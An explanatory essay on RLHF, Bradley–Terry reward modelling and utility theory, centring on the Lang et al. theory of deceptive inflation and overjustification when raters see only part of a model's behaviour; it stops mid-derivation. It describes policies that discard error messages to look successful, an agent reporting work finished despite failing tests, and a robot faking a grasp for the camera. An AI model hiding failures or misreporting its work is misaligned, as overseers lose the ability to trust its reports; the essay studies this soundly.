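# Why Human Preferences Over Long AI Responses Resist a Stable Utility Function: Hidden Information and High Dimensionality

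## How comparisons become a reward, and what that assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its responses. A rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score any response, and developers then train the first model to produce responses that score highly. The method began in control problems, where it taught AI agents behaviours that were hard to specify by hand. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from there through text summarisation to chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

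Learning a reward from comparisons is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, contrasts the question "Who is the president of the United States?", which has a right answer, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which doesn't. It prints poems by two chatbots to show how hard it is to say which is better. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass a test, and they use preferences for other requests.

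Training treats the score, a single number, as a measure of what people want. This assumes that a rater's preferences form what economists call a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option always has the higher number. It also assumes that the function is stable, meaning that the same response to the same prompt has the same value regardless of the day, the display, the wording of the question or the rater's current beliefs. There are two reasons to doubt these assumptions for long responses. First, a long response can contain dozens of claims, and the rater often lacks, or cannot check, the facts that determine whether it is good. Second, there are so many possible responses that any set of comparisons includes almost none of them.

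### The procedure

Developers usually start with a model that can already follow instructions passably, because they have trained it on example answers. They then collect comparisons, fit a model that scores responses, and train the original model to score well.

First, the model produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Some developers ask raters to pick the better of two responses, some ask them to rank a whole group, and Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most developers then reduce these judgments to pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, which discards any record of how much better the chosen one was. A ranking of six responses yields fifteen such pairs, but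 they are not independent evidence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, because comparisons from the same labelling task are so strongly correlated.

The second step trains the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a number, either alongside the part that predicts the next word or in its place.

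In the third step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each response gets a single score at the end, even if it is a thousand-word answer with nine sound paragraphs and one false one. The algorithm must use many such scores to determine which behaviors to strengthen.

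Left to itself this last step goes wrong, since the policy drifts towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r$ for the reward model's score, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

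averaged over prompts. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. OpenAI's team applied the penalty at every token, the word-fragment in which language models write, and gave the reason as mitigating overoptimisation of the reward model.

If the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When $\beta$ is 0.5, a 1-point lead in score multiplies the ratio of one response's probability to another's by about 7, and a 2-point lead multiplies it by about 55. The policy therefore depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so the source of those distances matters a great deal.

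### Where the distances come from

They come from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

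The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. To fit the scores, developers minimise the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, summed over all pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

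| Score gap between the two responses | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring one | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Lambert called preference models "entirely relative" for this reason in an early post on the subject, Interconnects' *costs v rewards v preferences*.

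Reward gaps also have to add up. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap from A to C must be 2, and the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. A ranking of A, B and C alone would not determine that percentage.

The gap between two responses' scores reflects how often people choose one over the other. If a fraction $p$ of comparisons favour A, the loss is lowest when the gap equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1 for a 73% majority and 4.6 for 99%. When the choice is unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the gap stays finite because the network has limited flexibility and developers stop training. The formula also does not depend on who made each choice. One rater who picks A 73% of the time produces the same gap as a hundred raters of whom 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

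### What a utility function requires

Turning a rater's comparisons into numerical rewards requires only two assumptions when the set of responses is finite and the responses are fixed. The rater must be able to compare any two responses (completeness), and the comparisons must not run in a circle (transitivity). We can then list the responses from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 2, 1000, would represent the ranking equally well.

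Such numbers are no good for averaging, and RLHF averages. A policy is a gamble over responses, and the training objective ranks policies by their expected score. The usual warrant for this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome some probability, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
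- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which uses the axioms to test language models, notes that this rules out lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration always trumps another however little of it is at stake.
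- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin-flip between A and some third thing is better than a coin-flip between B and that same third thing.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising an expected utility. As *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) states the result, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the person prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when $\mathbb{E}[u(A)]>\mathbb{E}[u(B)]$. The relative distances between these utilities also have meaning. Suppose a rater likes a correct medical answer best, an evasive one less and a dangerous one least, and is indifferent between the evasive answer for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the correct answer and a 10% chance of the dangerous one. If the dangerous answer has utility 0 and the correct one has utility 1, the evasive answer must have utility 0.9. The zero and the unit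 are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the rater's preferences determine every other utility.

Reasonable people can break these axioms. A rater violates continuity if they would accept no chance of the dangerous answer, however small, to get a correct answer instead of an evasive one. A user violates independence if they slightly prefer answer A to answer B but would rather get B every time than have an assistant that alternates between them. Ordinary RLHF data cannot reveal either attitude, because raters compare two finished texts and never two gambles.

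So RLHF measures distances by choice frequency but treats them as the theorem's distances. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) criticize this substitution in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They imagine two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements about the same size. In practice the problem is worse, because most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, and a single choice isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

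Why this matters becomes clear when a model cannot be best at everything. In their illustration one candidate model wins on two prompts out of three through small gains worth 0.2 each, and another wins on the third by removing a medical error worth 100. Count the wins and the first model looks better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm working only from "this one is better" judgements can pick the most preferred model in every case, however many judgements it has. The result is a worst-case one, and it would lose its force for a policy that could reach the top-ranked response on every prompt at once. Real policies can't, and there is some evidence that training does trade prompts against each other: in one run with direct preference optimisation, a variant that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, 27% of 100 held-out examples had a higher loss than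 at the outset. (A higher loss on an example need not mean a worse response to it.)

They also asked five raters how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly than the logistic curve, with thinner tails, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That conclusion seems too quick, because the model constrains how choices vary on a single pair but leaves open how the gap between responses varies across pairs. The thought experiment about spelling and medicine is a better argument because it doesn't depend on data.

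### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert and colleagues argue more generally that RLHF combined ideas from several fields, each of which meant something different by a number for how good something is, and that these differences were lost when the ideas were combined.

In control engineering, a cost is a formula that an engineer chooses, such as the energy a machine uses in a manoeuvre. It is physical and measurable, and there is often a provably best solution. The term "reward" came from experiments on animal learning, and in reinforcement learning it means a signal that the environment returns, such as the score in a game. A reward may be harder to optimise than a cost, but it is still a fixed function, so the same action in the same state returns the same number. Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes this. Preferences come from people and drift over time, and even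 the visual layout of the options can influence a choice. In RLHF, the number that represents a preference is an estimate fitted to past answers. In the Interconnects post, Lambert compares fitting this estimate to learning a score in an environment with several reward functions and no label showing which one was active at any moment.

Lambert rightly summarises the history as RLHF inheriting the optimisers of reinforcement learning without the guarantees. The missing guarantee is that the policy with the highest score is one that people would want. Once developers have trained a reward model and frozen it, it still gives the same text the same score every time, so the algorithm in the third step can optimise it like any other reward function.

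Lambert grants in the chapter that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the designer "license" to build a utility function, but argues that language tasks strain the theorem's conditions. By 2026 he had gone further, telling students in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for his RLHF course, that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can form cycles when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number.

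Some items on this list are more damaging than others. Circular preferences contradict an axiom outright. A person who cares about accuracy, tone and length can still weigh them into a consistent overall verdict, as people do when they buy a house, so having many dimensions contradicts no axiom. Drift is also compatible with the theorem, which describes one set of preferences at one time, but it undermines the practice of collecting a label in March and training on it in October. Lambert and colleagues argue mostly from economics, psychology and the philosophy of choice, and offer no measurements of people rating AI responses, though their argument is a strong reason to make them.

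The print edition of Lambert's chapter, *The Nature of Preferences* (Manning), concludes that RLHF will never be fully "solved" but is still useful, because in practice it deals with more tractable problems of style and performance rather than the full complexity of human values. This is plausible for style, which a rater can judge from the text alone, but less reassuring for a long answer about tax law, because most of what matters in judging it is not in the text.

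### Two meanings of "partially observed"

One strain Lambert mentions is that language requires a "partially observed" process, a phrase with two uses that are easy to confuse.

Lambert and colleagues model text generation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for an agent that must act on incomplete information about the state of the world. Here the agent with incomplete information is the policy, which observes the tokens so far and chooses the next one. It has no access to who the user is, what the user already knows or what the answer is for, except as far as the text reveals them. This makes the policy's task harder, but it need not corrupt the feedback, because a rater who knows everything relevant could still judge the result correctly.

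The other use describes the rater, who sees only part of what determines a response's value. An AI agent may run a set of software tests, three of which fail, and still report that the work is finished; the rater sees the report but may never see the log. With a long written answer, the rater sees every word but still lacks the facts needed to judge it, such as whether a cited court case exists or whether a dosage is right. The rater has to fill the gap with beliefs, which are the probabilities he or she assigns to the possible hidden facts. A formal theory describes what training on such a rater's feedback does to a policy. The doubts about hidden information concern this second use. The two uses can also describe opposite situations, since in the software example the policy has seen more than the rater.

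### Three separate questions

Critics of RLHF tend to conflate several ways in which a learned score could fail to represent what people prefer. These are easier to assess separately.

A rater might have no consistent ranking. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, and more data or a larger network will not help. Experiments are needed to show whether, and how often, people do this with AI responses.

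Alternatively, the rater might have a consistent ranking that depends on more than the text. Suppose that a rater prefers a confident answer on Monday, learns on Tuesday that its main source does not exist, and then prefers the cautious one. The change is rational, and the ranking was consistent on each day, but it depended partly on the rater's beliefs about the texts, and the reward model receives only the texts. Choices can also shift with the layout of the screen or the wording of the question, which are worse reasons than evidence for changing a preference. A rater who never learns the hidden information may rank texts with perfect consistency by how convincing they look. A stable utility function over texts does exist in that case, but it is the wrong one because it measures only how convincing a text looks.

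Finally, even a consistent ranking that depends only on the text could be impossible to learn from the available data. Lambert and colleagues remark that preference datasets are sparse relative to the complexity of what they represent. Unlike in the other two cases, more or better-chosen comparisons could in principle solve this problem, and the dispute is over how many it would take.

The most commonly reported statistic on reward models is how often they agree with human raters, which is roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons in the papers that Lambert and colleagues survey. Agreement in this range could result from raters who contradict themselves, raters who consistently react to information missing from the reward model's input, or a dataset that is too small, and the statistic alone can't distinguish these causes. It could also occur when nothing is wrong. If the typical reward gap between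 two responses were about 0.85, Bradley–Terry would predict that even a flawless reward model agrees with raters only 70% of the time.

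## Theory: what RLHF learns when raters see only part of the behaviour

Suppose a user asks a legal question and the policy can answer in one of two ways. A confident answer that cites a court case is worth +1 if the citation is sound and −2 if the case does not exist or the court decided something else. A cautious answer, correct but less useful, is worth 0.5. The rater doesn't have time to look up the case.

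If the rater thinks the citation is sound with probability 0.9, the confident answer has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the rater prefers it to the cautious answer, which is worth 0.5. But if such citations are sound only half the time, the confident answer is worth −0.5 on average, one point less than the cautious one. In general, a rater who thinks the citation is sound with probability $q$ gives the confident answer an expected value of $q-2(1-q)=3q-2$. This equals 0.5 at $q=5/6$, so the rater prefers the confident answer only when $q$ is above about 0.83.

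Suppose the same rater then reads about lawyers who filed invented citations, and their belief that the citation is sound falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The value of the confident answer drops from 0.7 to −0.5, and its predicted win rate against the cautious answer under Bradley–Terry falls from 55% to 27%. The utility of the same text has changed even though the rater still values a sound citation at 1 and a false one at −2.

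The rater's belief is harder to get right when the answer is long. Suppose the confident answer contains ten citations, a single false one makes it worth −2, and the rater treats them as independent. A rater who is 99% sure of each citation is 90% sure that all ten are sound, and prefers the confident answer. A rater who is 98% sure of each is only 82% sure of all ten, and the preference flips. Few people could tell whether they are 98% or 99% sure of a citation.

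### A valid utility function over the wrong thing

None of this violates the utility axioms. As long as the rater's belief stays fixed, their expected values rank all the texts without cycles, and the value of a gamble over texts is the probability-weighted average of the texts' values. The rater therefore has a valid utility function over what they can see.

As a training target, though, this function changes whenever the rater's belief changes. It also differs from the function the designer wants, which would depend on whether the court case exists. Collecting more comparisons from the same rater fixes neither problem, because the extra data only make the estimate of the 0.7 more precise.

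Pooling raters doesn't help much either. If half of them hold the belief 0.9 and half hold 0.5, the confident answer wins about 41% of comparisons, and the reward model gives it a value of about 0.13, which is 0.37 below the cautious answer. No rater assigns the confident answer that value, and hiring more trusting raters would raise it.

The problem is older than chat assistants. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports work with DeepMind in which people compared short video clips of a simulated agent's behaviour. An agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, and the clips showed raters everything that mattered. But in a grasping task, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth without any change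 to their goals or the learning algorithm. There is no obvious equivalent for a long legal memo, short of having someone check the citations.

### The model

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in general what RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part of the behaviour. They describe an episode as a trajectory, which is a sequence of states $\vec s$. Each state has a reward, and the return $G(\vec s)$ is the sum of those rewards. A policy's true value $J(\pi)$ is its average return. The policy can see the states, but the rater sees only the output of an observation function $O$, and two different trajectories can produce the same observation. For example, a failed installation that leaves no trace in the log looks the same to the rater as one that was never attempted.

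On seeing an observation $\vec o$, the rater assigns a probability $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ to each trajectory that might lie behind it. These probabilities have to sum to one, and that is all the model asks of them; they can come from careful reasoning or from a hunch. Arranged with one row per observation and one column per trajectory, they form the belief matrix $\mathbf B$. Multiplying it by the list of true returns gives the expected return of each observation in the rater's eyes. In the citation example the trajectories are a confident answer with a sound citation, a confident answer with a false one, and a cautious answer:

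$$\mathbf B\,G=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The rater then chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to these expected returns. Leaving out a constant that sets how noisy the choices are,

$$P(\vec o\succ\vec o')=\sigma\big((\mathbf B G)(\vec o)-(\mathbf B G)(\vec o')\big)$$

Standard RLHF has no place for a belief. The algorithm treats each choice as though the rater had compared the trajectories themselves. With unlimited comparisons, inverting the logistic function turns the choice frequencies into exact differences in value. For a rater who saw everything, those would be differences in true return. The comparisons would then determine $G$ up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this baseline from an earlier theorem by Skalse and others, and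 then change one assumption, that the rater sees everything. The differences are now differences in expected return under the rater's belief, so what the algorithm recovers, again up to a constant, is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=(\mathbf B G)\big(O(\vec s)\big)$$

Each trajectory gets the value a rater would guess from its appearance. Both confident answers score 0.7, whether or not the citation is sound. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the policy's average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which we can think of as its apparent value.

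*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes the problem to a mismatch between a reward model that receives whole trajectories and a rater whose view of them is obstructed. This fits the case of an agent whose log the rater never opens. But it can't be the whole explanation, because with a chat response the rater and the reward model receive the same text, and the false citation still scores 0.7. Trajectories that look alike to the rater get the same score, however much of them the reward model receives.

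### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors a rater can make about a single trajectory. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero otherwise. The rater with the 0.9 belief overestimates an answer with a false citation by 2.7 and underestimates one with a sound citation by 0.3. If a policy always gives the confident answer and half its citations are false, its average overestimation error $\bar E^+$ is 1.35 and its average underestimation error $\bar E^-$ is 0.15.

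They then name two ways in which a policy can compare badly with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true value.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and also a lower true value.

"Deceptive" follows a definition from the philosophical literature, in which deception is the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth. An optimiser can do that without representing anyone's beliefs, so the word doesn't imply intent. "Overjustification" is named after an effect in psychology. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor. Fifteen minutes would cover last week's work and leave time to plan, but the student spends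 the whole hour going over that work in detail. This leaves the advisor better informed but makes the research worse.

Their central result, Theorem 4.5, connects these definitions to training. It assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater (deterministic observations) and that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. If a policy $\pi^*$ has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value, and a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation relative to $\pi^*$, or overjustification, or both.

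The proof is short. For every trajectory the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals $G_{\text{obs}}-G$, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

$\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than $\pi^*$, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation together with higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation together with lower true value is called overjustification.

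Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result with numbers attached. Write $\Delta(\pi)$ for $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$, the net error in the rater's favourable direction. Then

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\Delta(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

so the extra error is at least as large as the true value lost. For the citations, always answering confidently has a net error of 1.2 and always answering cautiously has none. The true loss is 1, and the remaining 0.2 is the margin by which the confident answer looks better.

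The theorem follows almost directly from the fact that if training picks a worse policy because it looks better, raters must be misjudging at least one of the two. It doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or by how much. Its useful part is the second alternative, since few people would have guessed that a policy can go wrong by making raters better informed. The central step doesn't require either policy to be optimal, only that one looks better and is worse, so it also applies to a model before and after a training run that raised its reward score but lowered its quality.

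Raters can also be misled without any harm to the policy. In one appendix example, training selects the best of four actions even though raters overrate it. They confuse it with something better that is too risky to attempt. In another, the best action looks the same as a terrible one, so training selects a mediocre alternative, which raters underrate. The size of the overestimation error therefore does not show whether training selected a good action.

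The same arithmetic can favour policies that hide bad luck as well as misconduct. Lang and colleagues construct a case where the episode sometimes starts in a bad state that the policy did not cause. The policy can then take a useful extra step, but doing so would reveal the bad start. If the start is bad enough, the policy with the highest apparent value skips the step.

### Two software installations

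In the paper's main examples, an agent installs software from a command line while the rater reads only a log of the output. The examples are deliberately small, and every number in them can be worked out by hand.

In one example, the agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA succeeds with probability $p$ and is worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction to the command that discards error messages. This makes a failure $r$ points worse, since people dislike having failures hidden from them. A log that shows only the drivers is then ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater assigns to the hidden failure.

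Openly installing CUDA beats stopping, in true value, whenever $p$ is above 1/3. Discarding the errors is never better than leaving them in the log. The policy that discards them nevertheless has the higher apparent value of the two whenever

$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$ the threshold is 5/6, coincidentally the same as in the citation example. Suppose $p_H = 0.5$. A log with a visible error has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4. The rater thinks a log that mentions only the drivers is equally likely to be worth 1 or −5, so its value is −2. Discarding the error therefore gains 2 points each time the installation fails. The table below gives the totals for two of the settings the paper tests, both with $r=1$.

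| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value, p = 0.5 | Apparent value, p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5 | True value, p = 0.1 | Apparent value, p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success and failure are equally likely, open installation is best, but training selects the version that hides failures. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

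In the right-hand half of the table, the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But this rater is very suspicious and reads a log that stops there as a probable cover-up. Training therefore selects an agent that openly attempts the installation, even though it will probably fail, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a log that stops early. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid a false suspicion, which is an example of overjustification.

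An intermediate degree of suspicion would not fix this either. When $p$ lies between zero and 1/3, installing with errors discarded appears better than stopping by $p\,(10+p_H(5+r))$, which is positive for every belief the rater could hold. This is because stopping always leaves an ambiguous log, while the hidden attempt leaves the same log when it fails and occasionally produces a visible success. Any rater suspicious enough to rule out the hidden attempt leads the agent to choose the open one instead, so standard RLHF cannot find the right policy here whatever the rater believes about the ambiguous log.

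The other example reverses the logging. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer reports only errors, but a verbose option makes it report successes too. The paper's formulas correspond to 5 points for a success, −1 for a failure, and a penalty of $r$ for cluttering the log when the installation succeeds. A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed silently or that the agent never tried to install it. The rater assigns probability $p_D$ to a silent success.

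Take $p=0.5$ and $r=1$, and leave out Python, which is worth the same to every policy. The default installation has a true value of 2, the verbose one 1.5 and doing nothing 0. A trusting rater with $p_D=0.9$ gives silence a value of 4.5, and training selects the policy that does nothing at all. A distrustful rater with $p_D=0.1$ gives silence only 0.5, and training selects the verbose installation, which spends a point on each success to prove that it happened. The switch between them comes at

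$$p_D=\tfrac15\big(p(6-r)-1\big)$$

which is 0.3 for these numbers. The default installation, the best of the three, never wins. Whenever it succeeds it looks exactly like doing nothing, and doing nothing carries no risk of a visible failure.

The formal definition of overjustification covers more than the story about the doctoral student suggests. In the paper's results, the policy that does nothing counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. Its true value is lower than that of the default installation, and it has no underestimation error because it has no quiet successes for anyone to underestimate. But it doesn't justify anything to anybody, so not every case of overjustification involves an agent explaining too much.

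Lang and colleagues also fitted reward models to the choice probabilities of a simulated rater over all 28 pairs of trajectories and computed the best policy for each. They repeated this while varying the penalty and the rater's belief. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent installed NumPy verbosely although the formula predicted that it would skip it. These results test the algebra and whether an imperfectly fitted reward model still behaves as the theory predicts. They are not evidence about people, because the simulated rater was built to follow the theory's model of the rater.

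### How much depends on the assumptions

Much depends on the rater's belief staying fixed while the policy changes. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider a rater who knows the exact policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. This rater still misjudges individual trajectories, but the errors cancel, so the policy's apparent value equals its true value. For example, if citations are sound half the time, the rater assigns each one a 0.5 probability of being sound. The rater then underrates every sound citation by 1.5 and overrates every false one by 1.5, so the errors average to zero. This rater could work out the policy's average value without looking at any answers, because knowing the policy is enough.

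The case is unrealistic, as they say, but it shows that partial observation causes errors through raters' beliefs that don't fit the policy being judged. The belief that makes the errors cancel is different for each policy. Suppose the policy improves until its citations are sound 95% of the time. The confident answer is now worth 0.85, but a reward model fitted to the earlier comparisons still scores it at −0.5 and steers the policy away from it. Even perfect raters would have to keep relabelling as training went on.

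The theory also assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that raters compute expected returns and then choose with logistic noise. Lang and colleagues accept that real raters don't do this, but argue that the assumption is optimistic, so practical problems should be at least as bad as the ones they describe. That seems likely, but they haven't proved it, and some departures from rationality would help. In the CUDA example with even odds, a rater with an irrational dislike of silent logs would steer training to the right policy.

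The paper gives an example in which no way of rating outcomes would lead training to favour the best action. An agent can take action A, B or C, and C is best. C has a small chance of leading to A's outcome, which the rater can recognise, but otherwise leads to an outcome that looks identical to B's. The rater therefore gives B's outcome and C's usual outcome the same score. If that score is higher than A's, training favours B, which gets it every time. If it is lower, training favours A. A tie doesn't favour C either. This argument is stronger than the appeal to optimism because it makes assumptions only about what the rater can see, not about how the rater decides.

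Deterministic observation is harder to justify for long text. A rater who skims a two-thousand-word answer may catch an error on one reading and miss it on the next, so the same response doesn't always produce the same observation. The derivation of $G_{\text{obs}}$ then fails, because choice frequencies become averages of logistic curves, and inverting the logistic curve no longer recovers the difference in expected value. The accounting identity behind the theorem still holds if we define the apparent value as an average over readings, but RLHF would no longer maximise exactly that average.

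The paper also doesn't model an agent that tells the rater what it has done, such as an asset manager who reports gains that don't exist. In its model, the observation depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, whereas a chat response consists entirely of what the agent tells the rater. We can fit chat into the model by including both the text and the facts it is about in the state, but then the belief matrix has to specify how much the rater trusts every possible text. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't form beliefs about whole states in complex environments, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter. For legal advice, those features might be whether the citations are sound and whether the argument follows from them.

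The theory also assumes that the policy sees the full state, whereas a language model doesn't always know whether its citation is sound. The proof doesn't need this assumption, because it compares the values of two policies regardless of what either can see. The loss would be larger if the model did know. A policy that could tell sound citations from false ones, and answered cautiously whenever it had only a false one, would have a true value of 0.75 but an apparent value of 0.6 to the rater with the 0.9 belief. Always answering confidently has an apparent value of 0.7, so training would favour confident answers even when the policy knew the citation was false.

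Some of the information raters lack isn't available to anyone when they make the comparison, because whether advice was good may depend on what happens after the user follows it. *RLHS* (2025) therefore argues that the problem is wider than partial observation and arises wherever people are substantially uncertain about present facts, future consequences or both. The arithmetic is the same if the trajectory includes the consequences. In practice, though, a developer could pay someone to look up a court case today but would have to wait to learn how the lawsuit went.

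Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it drops the separate reward model but still fits an implicit reward to the same choices. Lang and colleagues cite a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh showing that, for a family of methods that includes this one, the policy maximises the implicit reward that best matches the rater's judgements. If those judgements are based on partial observations, that reward is again $G_{\text{obs}}$. A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could try to correct for them, and Lang and colleagues show that this recovers the true return in some cases but leaves an irreducible ambiguity in others.

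## Theory: whether the missing information can be corrected for

A designer who knows that the rater gives the citation a 90% chance of being sound could try to infer the rater's values from their choices and train the policy on those values instead of on how responses look to the rater. Whether this works depends on how much the choices reveal about those values.

Comparisons from a rater who sees everything reveal enough to identify the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what a learner can infer from several kinds of feedback when data are unlimited. It is the source of the full-observation baseline, in which comparisons determine every return up to a constant. They may still leave the reward of each state undetermined. For example, if every episode starts with a login and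 ends with a logout, giving a point for the login produces the same returns as giving it for the logout, so no comparison can distinguish the two reward functions. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because two reward functions that agree on all returns also agree on which policy is best.

### What stays undetermined

Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues covers a rater who sees only part of the behaviour. It assumes that the designer knows the belief matrix $\mathbf B$ exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The returns $G$ affect the rater's choices only through the product $\mathbf B G$, so any change $G'$ with $\mathbf B G'=0$ leaves every choice probability as it was. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of $\mathbf B$. Some of them are impossible, because a return has to be a sum of state rewards. If $\Gamma$ is the matrix that turns state rewards into returns,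 the achievable return functions form its image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$. The comparisons therefore determine the return up to a constant and up to any element of

$$\ker\mathbf B\;\cap\;\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

which the paper calls the ambiguity. If the overlap contains only zero, the correction works in principle.

The citation example shows what an ambiguity looks like. A confident answer with a sound citation and one with a false citation look identical to the rater, so all the comparisons can reveal is their average, weighted by the rater's belief. Fixing the cautious answer at 0.5 to settle the constant, the designer learns that

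$$0.9\,g_{\text{sound}}+0.1\,g_{\text{false}}=0.7$$

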